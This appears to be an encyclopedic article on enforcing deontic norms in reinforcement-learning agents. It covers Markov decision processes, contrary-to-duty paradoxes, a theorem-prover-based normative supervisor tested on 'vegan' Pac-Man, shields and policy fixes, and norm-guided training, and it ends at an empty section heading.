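# Deontic constraints on reinforcement learning policies and normative supervisors

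## Background: reward-maximising agents and the logic of norms

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which an agent finds out by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Researchers combine the two by writing rules of conduct in a formal language and making a learning agent follow them. They do so because the behaviour that earns the most reward can break those rules. For example, a delivery robot rewarded for speed will cut across a flower bed if that route is shorter and nothing in its training penalises it. The rules may come from law, custom or morality. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, deliberately does not distinguish between these sources and considers only how an agent can comply with whatever norms apply to it.

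### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts: a set S of states; the actions A(s) available to the agent in each state s; the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′; and a reward R(s, a), which may be negative. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. This matters for norms because many of them concern the past. For example, whether you owe a fine depends on whether you missed a deadline, and an MDP's state doesn't include that information unless the designer adds it.

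A policy π assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. Following it produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the agent's aim is a large discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state is the return to expect, on average, from following π from s onward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a first and following π after that:

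Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a park. It has two states, Loaded and Empty, and γ = 0.5. In Empty it can only pick up the next parcel, for no reward, which brings it to Loaded. In Loaded it has a choice. Crossing the lawn delivers the parcel for certain, earns 6 and leads to Empty. The path is longer, and the robot gets through in one time step only half the time, so the expected reward is 3; when it fails, it stays in Loaded. If the robot always crosses the lawn, then V(Loaded) = 6 + 0.5 · V(Empty) and V(Empty) = 0.5 · V(Loaded), which works out at 8 for Loaded and 4 for Empty. The Q-values in Loaded are:

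Q(Loaded, lawn) = 6 + 0.5 · 4 = 8

Q(Loaded, path) = 3 + 0.5 · (0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 8) = 6

So crossing the grass is optimal. The 6 is the value of keeping off the grass once and crossing it every time after that. A robot that always keeps to the path has a value of 4.8 in Loaded, so a rule against walking on the grass reduces this agent's value by 3.2.

The agent usually has to manage without knowing P and R. In Q-learning, the method that Neufeld uses throughout, it starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them after every step it takes:

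Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. During training the agent sometimes acts at random to try actions whose current estimated values are low.

The learning algorithm uses "Loaded" and "lawn" only as names, and nothing in the MDP so far represents grass. A labelled MDP adds a labelling function L, which lists the basic propositions that are true in each state, or of each state and action. In the park, L attaches "grass" to the pair (Loaded, lawn) but not to (Loaded, path). A rule can then refer to grass in general and apply in another park with different states. A person or a sensor has to supply the labels, and either can get them wrong.

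### Kinds of norm

A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, often with a condition attached. O(p) makes p obligatory. F(p) forbids p, and deontic logicians define it as O(¬p), an obligation that p not be the case. The conditional norm O(a | b) makes a obligatory whenever b holds. Neufeld gives the example O(lock | night), the duty to lock the door at night. An agent violates such a norm at any step where b is true and a is not. This test works for duties that hold moment by moment, like wearing a helmet while cycling, but it works poorly for a duty to go shopping when your spouse asks, because you cannot tell from any single moment whether you have failed.

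Permission can be weak or strong. Whistling in the street is weakly permitted because nobody has forbidden it. Logicians write this absence of a prohibition as P(p) = ¬O(¬p). An ambulance driver who may pass a red light has a strong permission, which is stated explicitly and makes an exception to a prohibition that otherwise applies.

Constitutive norms make one thing count as another in a given context, as when driving at 65 km/h counts as speeding in a residential street. They forbid nothing by themselves. A hospital might forbid violating patients' privacy and add that opening a certain file counts as doing so. The constitutive norm is needed to conclude that somebody who opened the file broke the rule, and to explain why opening it was wrong. Learning agents need such norms constantly, because their actions are things like "move north", while the rules people care about concern privacy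 or harm.

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when someone has violated another obligation. For example, you ought to return library books on time, but if you do not, you must pay a fine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* connects these obligations with apology, compensation and damage control, where what people do after a wrong still matters. Neufeld distinguishes two cases that look alike. Sometimes meeting the follow-up duty makes up for the breach, so a borrower may keep books late as often as she likes if she pays the fine. In other cases, the breach remains bad whatever follows. The standard example is that you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to murder gently.

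### Why a norm is not a hard constraint

An agent can violate a norm, but it cannot violate a hard constraint such as a wall in a maze. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, which uses answer set programming (ASP, a form of logic programming), Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) identify this as a main difference between norms and other constraints. The possibility of violation is useful in the library example, because a database that enforced the three-week limit as a hard constraint could not record an overdue book, so no fine would ever fall due.

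One norm can also override another. Speeding is wrong, but a parent with a dying child in the car ought to speed. The overridden norm can still have force. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child. Saving the child is plainly right, but the promise still explains why the rescuer feels she should apologise.

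An exception is easy to confuse with a contrary-to-duty obligation. Hatschka and colleagues analyse a set of rules about cottages that shows the difference: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so a white fence inland still breaks the first rule, though less badly than a green one would. The third is an exception, so even a green fence by the sea breaks no rule. An engineer who encoded the second rule as "a fence is fine if it is white" would wrongly permit white fences inland.

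Finally, every action available to an agent may violate some norm. The agent then faces a normative dilemma, which Neufeld calls a "normative deadlock". For example, if your employer expects you at work during your mother's birthday party, you break an obligation whatever you do. If the norms were hard constraints, the agent would have no action left.

### Chisholm's example

The most studied system in the field is standard deontic logic, which treats obligation much as modal logic treats necessity. O(p), meaning that p is obligatory, is true if p is true in every ideal world, or every possible world where things go as they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the system's characteristic principles. If O(p → q) and O(p) are true, then so is O(q). Obligations never conflict, so O(p) and O(¬p) cannot both be true. Every logical truth is obligatory,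 which is odd but causes few problems.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a small case that this logic cannot represent. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, set it out with g for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming":

- Jones ought to go: O(g).
- It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O(¬t).
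- He does not go: ¬g.

All four sentences can be true together, and the situation they describe is common. But O(g) and O(g → t) yield O(t), while ¬g and ¬g → O(¬t) yield O(¬t). Standard deontic logic does not allow both O(t) and O(¬t), so the four formulas are inconsistent.

Rewriting the conditionals does not help. If the duty to announce the visit becomes g → O(t), it follows from ¬g alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true. If the duty to keep quiet becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from O(g) alone. Either way, a sentence that adds information becomes redundant. Dropping the principle that obligations never conflict also has a serious drawback. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in every logic of this modal family a single pair O(t) and O(¬t) makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

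The conditional operator does better. In a semantics due to Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, worlds are ranked from better to worse, and O(a | b) holds when a is true in all the best worlds where b is true. O(t | g) and O(¬t | ¬g) are then consistent, but O(¬t) no longer follows from O(¬t | ¬g) and the fact ¬g. This is a serious loss for an agent that has to act, because once it has broken a norm, it can derive no instruction from the logic for its actual situation. Restoring that inference while keeping the one that derives O(t) from O(g) brings back the contradiction.

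McNamara and Prakken report a repair by the logician Donald Nute, in which O(t) follows from O(g) only as long as there is no evidence that Jones has broken his duty to go. New information can then cancel an earlier conclusion, which classical logic never allows. Defeasible deontic logic, which Neufeld builds on, similarly lets stronger rules or exceptions defeat weaker ones. Reasoning about violated duties is more pressing for a learning agent than for Jones, because an agent in an uncertain world can violate a norm through bad luck, and may do so thousands of times during training.

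### Norms over time and under chance

The duty to go shopping needs a language for sequences of events, and for that researchers borrow temporal logics from software verification. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds to ordinary logic the operators "next", "until", "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). Many papers write F and G for ◇ and □; the symbols avoid a clash with F for prohibition. LTL describes infinite sequences. Its variant LTLf describes finite ones, such as a single game or one working day. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds bounds on how likely an event is. Here are two LTLf formulas and one from PCTL, each with its reading:

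- □¬grass: "At every step, the robot is not on the grass."
- □(asked → ◇shop): "At every step, if your spouse asks you to go shopping, then at that step or a later one you go."
- Pr≤0.05[◇grass]: "The probability that the robot is ever on the grass is at most 5 per cent."

On an infinite sequence, no delay proves that you have broken the duty to go shopping, because you might still go tomorrow. On a finite sequence, you have broken it if the sequence ends before you go. The PCTL formula instead describes all the runs that could follow from a state, weighted by their probability. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens in an MDP, and a computer can calculate the probabilities. For example, a robot that strays onto the grass with a probability of 1 per cent at each choice has a probability of about 9.6 per cent of doing so at least once in ten choices, and if it works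 for ever it will almost surely stray.

Deontic logic can express things that temporal logic cannot. A temporal formula such as □¬grass is true or false of what happens, and when it is false, it does not specify a fine or a second-best behaviour. Neufeld proves that no operator of linear temporal logic (LTL) can directly represent obligation, and gives an algorithm that translates some sets of norms into LTL formulas describing compliant behaviour. For other sets, no such translation exists.

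### The Pac-Man test game

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The agent steers Pac-Man through a maze, one cell at a time, and tries to eat all the food pellets while two ghosts move around the maze. In Neufeld's set-up, each ghost continues straight until it reaches an intersection, then picks a direction at random. Touching a ghost normally ends the game, but when Pac-Man eats one of the maze's two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a while and Pac-Man can eat them.

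| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each time step | −1 |
| Eating a food pellet | +10 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 |
| Eating the last food pellet (win) | +500 |
| Touching a ghost that is not scared (loss) | −500 |

The usual maze measures 20 by 11 cells and has 97 food pellets. Clearing it takes more than 100 steps, so food and victory bring at most about 970 + 500 − 100 = 1370 points. Each ghost can be eaten once per power pellet, which adds up to 800 points and raises the maximum to about 2170.

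Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, introduced the rule that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts, and taught it to the agent only through example games. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote the rule as an explicit prohibition and named the game "vegan" Pac-Man. Their "vegetarian" variant prohibits eating only the blue ghost and lets the agent eat the orange one. Obeying the vegan rule perfectly means forgoing more than a third of the maximum score. Without the supervisor, Neufeld's trained agent won 90.9 per cent of 1000 test games, with an average of 1607.6 points, and ate about 1.7 ghosts per game. Neufeld also uses a miniature maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, one power pellet and 11 food pellets, in which the agent won 68.5 per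 cent of games and ate the ghost in most of them.

The rule takes some work to apply because Pac-Man has no action called "eat". It can only move north, south, east or west, or stop, so a constitutive norm has to make moving north, for example, count as eating a ghost when a scared ghost is within reach in that direction. Even then, the ghost may move away and not be eaten. The game is much easier than the street in that the program has access to every ghost's exact position and whether it is scared.

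### Where a norm can enter

A norm can be enforced by restricting the actions from which the policy chooses. The normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues reasons about the norms in force in the current state and removes the actions that would violate them. The trained policy then chooses among the remaining actions. In the park, the supervisor removes "lawn", so the robot takes the path. When the norms change, an engineer can edit the rules without retraining the agent. However, the Q-values were learned without the norm. The path's Q-value is still 6, which assumes that the robot will cross the lawn next time, but the correct value under the norm is 4.8.

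The designer can instead put the norm into the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Pac-Man learns with two objectives, the game score and penalties for violating norms. Whether an agent complies then depends on the size of the penalty. If the park robot loses 2 points each time it touches the grass, crossing remains optimal, so it still crosses. It takes the path only if the penalty is above 2.4. Knoks and Slavkovik explain this by noting that rewards come in degrees, as good and bad do, whereas an action is either right or wrong. A penalty can make crossing the lawn worse, but whether the agent treats it as forbidden depends on all the other rewards and penalties.

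A norm can also be used to test a whole policy. An engineer fixes the policy, computes whether it satisfies a formula such as Pr≤0.05[◇grass] (the probability of ever reaching grass is at most 0.05), and changes the policy if it does not. This check covers situations the robot has never met, but it requires the transition probabilities P, which a Q-learner does not have. Some researchers go further and derive the agent's obligations from the model, using stit logic, a logic of agency built on the phrase "the agent sees to it that".

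## Filtering actions with a theorem prover

The normative supervisor works on an agent that has already learned its task. At every time step, the agent sends the supervisor its current state and the actions available to it. The supervisor returns a shorter list, and the trained policy picks from that. Neufeld writes the result as a small change to the ordinary policy:

π_N(s) = the action a in A_N(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

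Here A_N(s) contains only the actions that violate no norm in state s. If every action violates a norm, it contains those that the supervisor scores as the lesser evil. The filtering does not change the trained Q-values.

A translator produces the list of permitted actions using a theorem prover called SPINdle. The translator turns the agent's observations into logical facts and the norms into rules. SPINdle derives the obligations that hold in the current state, and the translator removes every action that would violate one. Neufeld and colleagues published the design in 2021. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested it on more games and sets of norms in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement‑learning policies* (2022).

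### Defeasible deontic logic

The input to the prover is a defeasible theory, which has four parts: a set of facts, a set of constitutive rules, a set of regulative rules (the obligations, prohibitions and permissions), and a superiority relation, written >, which says which rule wins when two conflict. The rules come in three strengths:

- A strict rule, a → b, has no exceptions. Whenever a holds, so does b.
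- A defeasible rule, a ⇒ b, establishes b unless there is evidence to the contrary.
- A defeater, a ⇝ b, never establishes b. It can only stop a defeasible rule from establishing the opposite.

A letter after the arrow shows whether the rule is constitutive (C) or regulative (O). For example, "night ⇒O lock" makes it obligatory to lock the door at night, unless something defeats the rule.

To derive an obligation O(p) from such rules, the prover goes through three stages:

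1. It finds an argument for p, which is a strict or defeasible regulative rule whose conclusion is p and whose conditions all hold.
2. It collects the possible counter-arguments, which are all the regulative rules whose conclusion is ¬p.
3. It rebuts each counter-argument, either by showing that one of its conditions fails or by finding an applicable rule for p that is superior to it.

Suppose the park robot has the rule "⇒O ¬grass", which has no conditions and so always applies. The park's managers then allow the robot onto the lawn when the path is flooded. The engineer writes this strong permission as the defeater "flood ⇝O grass". On a dry day, the prover finds the argument for ¬grass, dismisses the flood rule as a counter-argument because there is no flood, and derives O(¬grass). On a wet day, the counter-argument stands and no superior rule rebuts it, so the prover cannot derive O(¬grass).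 The robot may then cross the lawn but does not have to, because a defeater cannot create an obligation.

If the engineer had made the ban on grass a strict rule, the lawn would remain forbidden during a flood. To oblige the robot to cross the lawn when it carries medicine, the engineer must add a defeasible rule, "medicine ⇒O grass", and rank it above the ban. Without the ranking, each rule blocks the other and the prover derives neither obligation.

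Because a defeater establishes nothing, no other rule can depend on a permission expressed that way. Neufeld therefore writes a permission as two rules. One derives the statement that the act is permitted, and the other uses that statement to block the prohibition. In one game, a merchant gathers wood and ore on the way to market. The norms forbid deforestation but let the merchant pick up wood if it carries none. A further rule depends on that permission, since it says that whoever may pick up wood may also cut it. Under the supervisor, the merchant cut and took one piece of wood, left all the other trees alone, and collected the ore.

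More expressive deontic logics exist, but many require heavy computation and few have a working prover. In defeasible deontic logic, the time needed to derive every conclusion grows linearly with the size of the theory. During the vegan Pac-Man tests, the theory rarely had more than 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97 milliseconds.

### One decision, step by step

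Suppose Pac-Man stands at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, at column 2, row 5. The translator writes three facts: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) and scared. The rules that matter are these:

- range: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) →C inNorthRange
- vegan: ⇒O ¬eat
- north: scared, inNorthRange, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North

The translator writes a new range rule for the current positions, because the prover slows down when given a rule for every pair of cells in the maze. The ghost counts as in range because it is one step from the cell that Pac-Man would enter. The ghost may well move elsewhere, but the supervisor treats any move that could result in eating a ghost as if it did.

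The derivation then runs as follows:

1. The two positions are facts, so the range rule gives inNorthRange.
2. The vegan rule has no conditions, and no rule in the theory supports eating. The prover derives O(¬eat).
3. All three conditions of the north rule now hold, and no rule supports going north. The prover derives O(¬North).

The translator deletes North from the list and returns South, East, West and Stop if no walls are in the way. A policy that has learned to chase scared ghosts probably gave North the highest Q-value, so it selects the action with the second-highest. If the ghost had been in the adjacent cell, the matching rule for Stop would have applied too, because the ghost could then step onto Pac-Man.

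The natural way to write that going north counts as eating the ghost is "North →C eat". The north rule has a different form because the supervisor deletes an action only if the prover derives a prohibition of that very action. The prover doesn't reason backwards from "eating is forbidden" to "whatever counts as eating is forbidden", so the engineer has to write that inference out by hand.

The trick works for prohibitions but can fail for obligations. Suppose an agent must pay, and can pay by card or in cash. If the engineer writes one rule that derives a duty to use the card from the duty to pay, and another that derives a duty to use cash, the prover derives both duties. The agent can only do one thing at a time, so each duty forbids the other action. Neufeld solves this with a second version of the supervisor, which tests the actions one by one. It adds "the agent pays by card" as a fact,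 runs the prover, and rejects the action only if some obligation holds that the agent has not met, so both ways of paying pass. This version is slower because it has to run the prover once for every available action, while the first version usually runs it once per step.

### The Pac-Man tests

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues tested the first version on two trained policies. The "safe" policy came from training that did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so the agent learned to avoid both. The "hungry" policy came from training that did, and the agent learned to hunt the scared ones. Each row of the table gives the result of 100 games.

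| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none | 88% | 1189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry | none | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe | vegan | 89% | 1193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | vegan | 92% | 1211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry | vegetarian, with "danger" rule | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

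Under the vegan rule, the hungry policy went from eating 1.7 ghosts per game to eating none. It won 92 of 100 games, up from 87, but that difference could easily be chance. Its score fell by about 290 points, slightly less than the value of 1.7 ghosts.

In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues trained the agent on 250 games, up from 100, and tested it on 1000. With the hungry policy, the agent ate 43 ghosts under the vegan rule, compared with about 1740 without it. At that rate, it would eat about four ghosts in 100 games, so the 2021 results of zero eaten ghosts were partly luck or a result of the shorter training. The filter still prevented more than 97 per cent of the violations, and the agent won 90.7 per cent of its games, almost the same as without the filter.

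An explicit rule did not clearly prevent violations better than training by example. Noothigattu and colleagues' agent, which learned the rule from example games, ate 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1268.5 on average, while the supervised hungry agent ate 0.043 and scored 1209.9.

The filter reduced performance much more in the miniature maze. Neufeld reports that the agent ate no ghosts in 1000 games, but its win rate fell from 68.5 to 46.6 per cent and its average score from 441.7 to 25.2. This is probably because a maze of 15 cells has few safe places, so the agent often loses the game when the filter blocks its best move.

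### Violation reports

When no compliant action exists, the supervisor saves a report with the time, the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and the available actions. An engineer can feed the saved state back into the supervisor to see which rules applied. In the vegan games, these reports showed that Pac-Man was trapped every time it ate a ghost. It was nearly always in a corridor or a corner with a scared ghost on either side, though once in two thousand games it was in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance.

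Neufeld and colleagues prove that these are the only two situations in which the vegan rule leaves no compliant move. If Pac-Man can move in three or more directions, two ghosts cannot block them all. The filter therefore fails only when Pac-Man is already trapped, and an agent that planned ahead could often have stayed out of the corridor.

Under the vegetarian rule, which protects only the blue ghost, Pac-Man should be able to escape the corridor trap by eating the orange ghost. Yet Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in the first 100 games, and the supervisor had saved no report of it. This happened because, when Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the game's program makes the ghost scared before deciding who eats whom. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the move broke no rule.

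In response, Neufeld and colleagues marked certain places in the maze as dangerous and added a norm against entering them while a ghost was near. The norm has the same form as the vegan one:

- avoid: ⇒O ¬enterDanger
- north: dangerToNorth, ghostNearDanger, O(¬enterDanger) ⇒O ¬North

Neufeld and colleagues did not have to retrain the agent. In the next 100 games, it ate no blue ghosts, compared with one in 100 games without the rule. This difference is very weak evidence that the rule helped, and in the 1000-game tests of 2022 the agent ate no blue ghosts even without it, which Neufeld and colleagues attribute to the longer training. The argument for keeping the rule is that it prevents a rare accident without visibly reducing the agent's win rate, which was 90.1 per cent with the rule and 89.3 per cent without it.

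The pellet case also shows that the supervisor can only report violations it recognises. The only clue here was an eaten ghost with no matching report. Comparing the reports with the game's score sheet reveals such cases, but an engineer who supervises a delivery robot may have no independent count of the harm done.

### Changing the rules

Because the rules are easy to edit, Neufeld and colleagues (2022) tried eight sets of norms, seven of which appear in the table. All the rows show the hungry policy over 1000 games.

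| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1209.9 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, with "danger" rule | 90.1% | 1361.1 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Vegan, "cautious" | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegan, "over-cautious" | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
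| Vegan, "all-or-nothing" | 91.4% | 1231.7 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Vegan, "switch" | 90.6% | 1215.8 | 0.025 | 0.043 |

The cautious norms forbid Pac-Man to enter the two cells that hold power pellets. This guarantees that it never eats a ghost, since the ghosts never become scared. Pac-Man can still win without the power pellets, but it won only 13.9 per cent of its games. One reason is that the forbidden cells act as walls and create new dead ends. The other is that the Q-values came from training without the norm. If the policy rates the move onto the pellet highest and the filter removes it, the second choice may be Stop. Pac-Man then keeps choosing Stop until a ghost arrives. The over-cautious norms close off whole regions of the maze, including ordinary food that Pac-Man needs to win, so it lost every game.

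Filtering with the vegan rule did not reduce the agent's victories, because the rule only removes a bonus that the agent doesn't need in order to win. Filtering can hurt performance more when a norm blocks something on the agent's usual route, because the agent's plan then no longer works and the filter gives it no way to make another.

Once Pac-Man has eaten one ghost, the all-or-nothing norms permit it to eat any others, while the switch norms permit it to eat only others of the same colour. Both permissions are defeaters, such as "violated ⇝O eat", and depend on a record of past violations that the supervisor keeps between steps. In 1000 games under the all-or-nothing norms, Pac-Man committed 55 violations but ate 97 ghosts, because the later ones were allowed. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the extra rewards influenced what the agent learned in training and led it into more traps.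 The eighth set of norms, which is missing from the table, adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to the vegan rule. If Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In a trap taken from an earlier report, this obligation changed the supervisor's advice from "any of the available moves" to Stop.

Neufeld's dissertation also tests a direct conflict between norms. Pac-Man must eat the orange ghost whenever it is in range, but the vegan rule forbids eating any ghost. The superiority relation gives priority to the duty to eat. The dissertation reports an average of only 0.034 orange ghosts eaten per game, which would mean that the agent hardly ever did its duty. This is probably a misprint, because the agent's average score of 1343.5 is almost identical to that of the vegetarian agent, which ate 0.79 orange ghosts per game.

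### Explaining a refusal

The supervisor derives every deletion from a chain of rules, so it can show why it removed an action. In one of Neufeld's variants, the only duty is to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. Pac-Man behaves exactly as it does under the vegan rule, but an engineer can now trace a ban on moving north to the duty of benevolence.

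*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) turns such chains into answers for users. Its filter, rebuilt on answer set programming, counts the violations each action would cause and keeps the actions with the fewest. In the paper's example, a passenger asks a taxi to go east to a hotel, but it goes west. The explanation lists what would be true under each action and which duties each would violate. It then gives the reasons for going west. There is a hurricane, which counts as an emergency, and in an emergency the taxi must be at a safe place. The taxi is not at one, so it must head towards one, and the shelter is to the west.

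Sometimes every action violates a norm, and several tie for the fewest violations. The program can then compare the values that the violated norms promote, and the explanation includes this comparison. For the taxi, safety takes precedence over the duty to deliver the passenger. The agent uses Q-values only to choose among the actions that remain after these steps, and the Q-values contain no reasons for that choice.

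The taxi example also shows that compliance can reduce the number of deliveries. Over 100 episodes, the unfiltered taxi delivered 98 per cent of its passengers, and the filtered one delivered 55 per cent. The filtered taxi always headed for safety when it had to, whereas the unfiltered taxi failed to do so about seven times per episode. But the filtered taxi sometimes waited in a safe place for so long that time ran out before it could deliver anyone. This behaviour, which may be appropriate in a hurricane, follows from the norms that the engineer wrote, so the 55 per cent figure is little evidence of how well the filter works.

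### Looking further ahead

The supervisor's most serious weakness is that it judges only the next action. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route uses a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance and makes it turn round, so it arrives late. If the road leading there is one-way, the car cannot legally turn round either, so it has to break a rule, even though a legal route was available at the start of the journey.

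Shields avoid this problem by identifying unsafe actions before the agent starts work. To build the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), an engineer describes safe behaviour in linear temporal logic and supplies a model of how the environment can respond to the agent's actions. A program then computes which actions could lead to a state where the agent can no longer prevent a violation, and the shield blocks them. A shield for the car would keep it out of the one-way road.

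A shield needs that model, however, whereas the supervisor needs only the current observations and some basic knowledge of how the game works. If the rules change, the shield has to be computed again, but the supervisor applies an edited rule at the next step. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a shield also inherits the limits of linear temporal logic, so it cannot represent contrary-to-duty obligations such as library fines. Some researchers use "shield" more loosely. Hatschka and colleagues, for example, apply it to their Pac-Man filter, which resembles the supervisor but states the norms in answer set programming.

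Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the supervisor for ignoring violations by future actions, and propose planning a few steps ahead while the agent runs. They call the result a policy fix. Suppose the agent has just violated a norm Φ at time t. Each later violation has a penalty p, and a candidate policy π″ may lead to many different courses of events, depending on what the environment does. The candidate gets the score of its worst case:

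worst(π″) = the largest possible value of Σ p(Φ, s, t′), summed over the states s at all later times t′

The fix is the policy with the lowest worst-case score. If several policies tie, the program chooses the one closest to the preferences in the agent's Q-table, which should preserve most of the reward. If the fix's score is zero, Adam and Eiter call it strict.

Finding such a policy for the whole future is generally far too slow, so the plan covers only k steps and is by default recomputed at every step. One part of the program guesses a sequence of k actions for the agent, and the other checks that the norm holds under every possible response from the environment. If no sequence passes this check, the program minimises the penalties.

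Adam and Eiter illustrate this with a board game in which a gardener walks to a target cell and kills any plant or frog it steps on. Of the two, only frogs can move. After training, the gardener takes the shortest route and kills whatever is in the way. When the engineer adds the norm "do not kill", a two-step plan is enough to get the gardener around a plant. With a frog nearby, a two-step plan still prevents killing, but the gardener may never reach the target because the frog could always jump into the gardener's path. For such cases, they offer a variant that weighs the penalties against the expected reward, so the norm no longer has strict priority.

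Policy fixes therefore lie between the supervisor and the shield. With k = 1, a fix would work much like the supervisor. A larger k catches traps up to k steps away, but no further, and takes longer to compute. The program also needs a model of each action's possible outcomes, but not their probabilities. Each plan is a fixed sequence of actions that has to work whatever the frogs do, so the program can reject routes that would be safe for an agent that watches the frogs and reacts. Computing a new plan at every step makes up for some of this.

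Adam and Eiter present the fixes as a stopgap that keeps the agent working until someone trains a new policy that takes the norm into account. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) aim to teach norms on the fly to agents whose policy is a neural network. Lopez-Miguel describes the method as building rule-based knowledge into the network by letting the agent learn from demonstrations. The norm then becomes part of the policy, so the agent no longer has to settle for its second choice.

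## Using the supervisor's verdicts as a training signal

The filter acts on an agent that has already made its plans, which is why it did so much damage in the miniature maze. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* moves the supervisor into training instead. The agent may now take any action it likes, but if SPINdle derives a prohibition of that action, the agent receives a negative reward:

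R_N(s, a) = p if the prover derives O(¬a) in state s, and 0 otherwise

Neufeld calls this norm-guided reinforcement learning. Every violation receives the same penalty p. The rules determine which events are penalized, so the designer doesn't have to choose them by hand.

The agent learns two separate Q-functions, Q_x from the ordinary task reward and Q_N from the penalties. If p is −1, Q_N(s, a) is minus the number of violating steps expected after action a, with later ones discounted. This lets the agent plan ahead. For example, entering a corridor breaks no rule, so the filter permits it. But if one entry in ten ends two steps later with Pac-Man trapped and eating a ghost, Q_N for entering the corridor is −0.1 · γ², while Q_N for a safe detour is 0.

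### Weights and priorities

The two Q-functions often favour different actions, so the agent needs a way to combine them. Linear scalarisation adds them up, with a positive weight w on the norms:

Q(s, a) = Q_x(s, a) + w · Q_N(s, a)

Thresholded lexicographic selection gives the norms priority. It caps each Q-value at a threshold C:

CQ(s, a) = min(Q(s, a), C)

The agent keeps the actions with the highest capped Q_N and, among those, takes the one with the highest Q_x. The cap makes all actions above the threshold count as equally good, which is useful when an objective only needs to be met well enough. Neufeld sets the threshold for the norms at 0. Q_N is never above 0, so the cap has no effect and the norms have strict priority.

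*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives an example with three actions. The last three columns show each action's weighted sum for different values of w.

| Action | Q_x | Q_N | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| b | 20 | −1 | 19 | 10 | −10 |
| c | 15 | −0.2 | 14.8 | 13 | 9 |

Lexicographic selection picks action a, the only one with no expected violations. Scalarisation picks b if the weight w is below 6.25, c if it is between 6.25 and 25, and a if it is above 25. Neufeld uses a theorem by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to show that if some policy does best on the norms from every state, there is always a weight that makes the agent put the norms first. The designer still has to find that weight, which depends on the rewards. Alcaraz objects to any such trade-off because, if rewards have no upper limit,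 a large enough reward can always outweigh the violation.

Under the priority rule, the size of the penalty doesn't matter. If p changes from −1 to −5, every expected total of penalties becomes five times as large, so the Q_N values in the table become 0, −5 and −1. Their order stays the same, and the priority rule uses only the order. In general, for any policy and any two penalties p and q:

V_N,p(s) = (p / q) · V_N,q(s)

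Because p / q is positive, a policy that is best under one penalty is also best under the other. With scalarisation, however, changing p from −1 to −30 has exactly the same effect as changing the weight w from 1 to 30. The theorem therefore means the designer need not choose a penalty only if the norms have priority. Otherwise, the designer faces the same choice when setting w. Neufeld proves the claim but does not test it experimentally, since every agent in the paper trained with a penalty of −1.

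### Norm-guided Pac-Man

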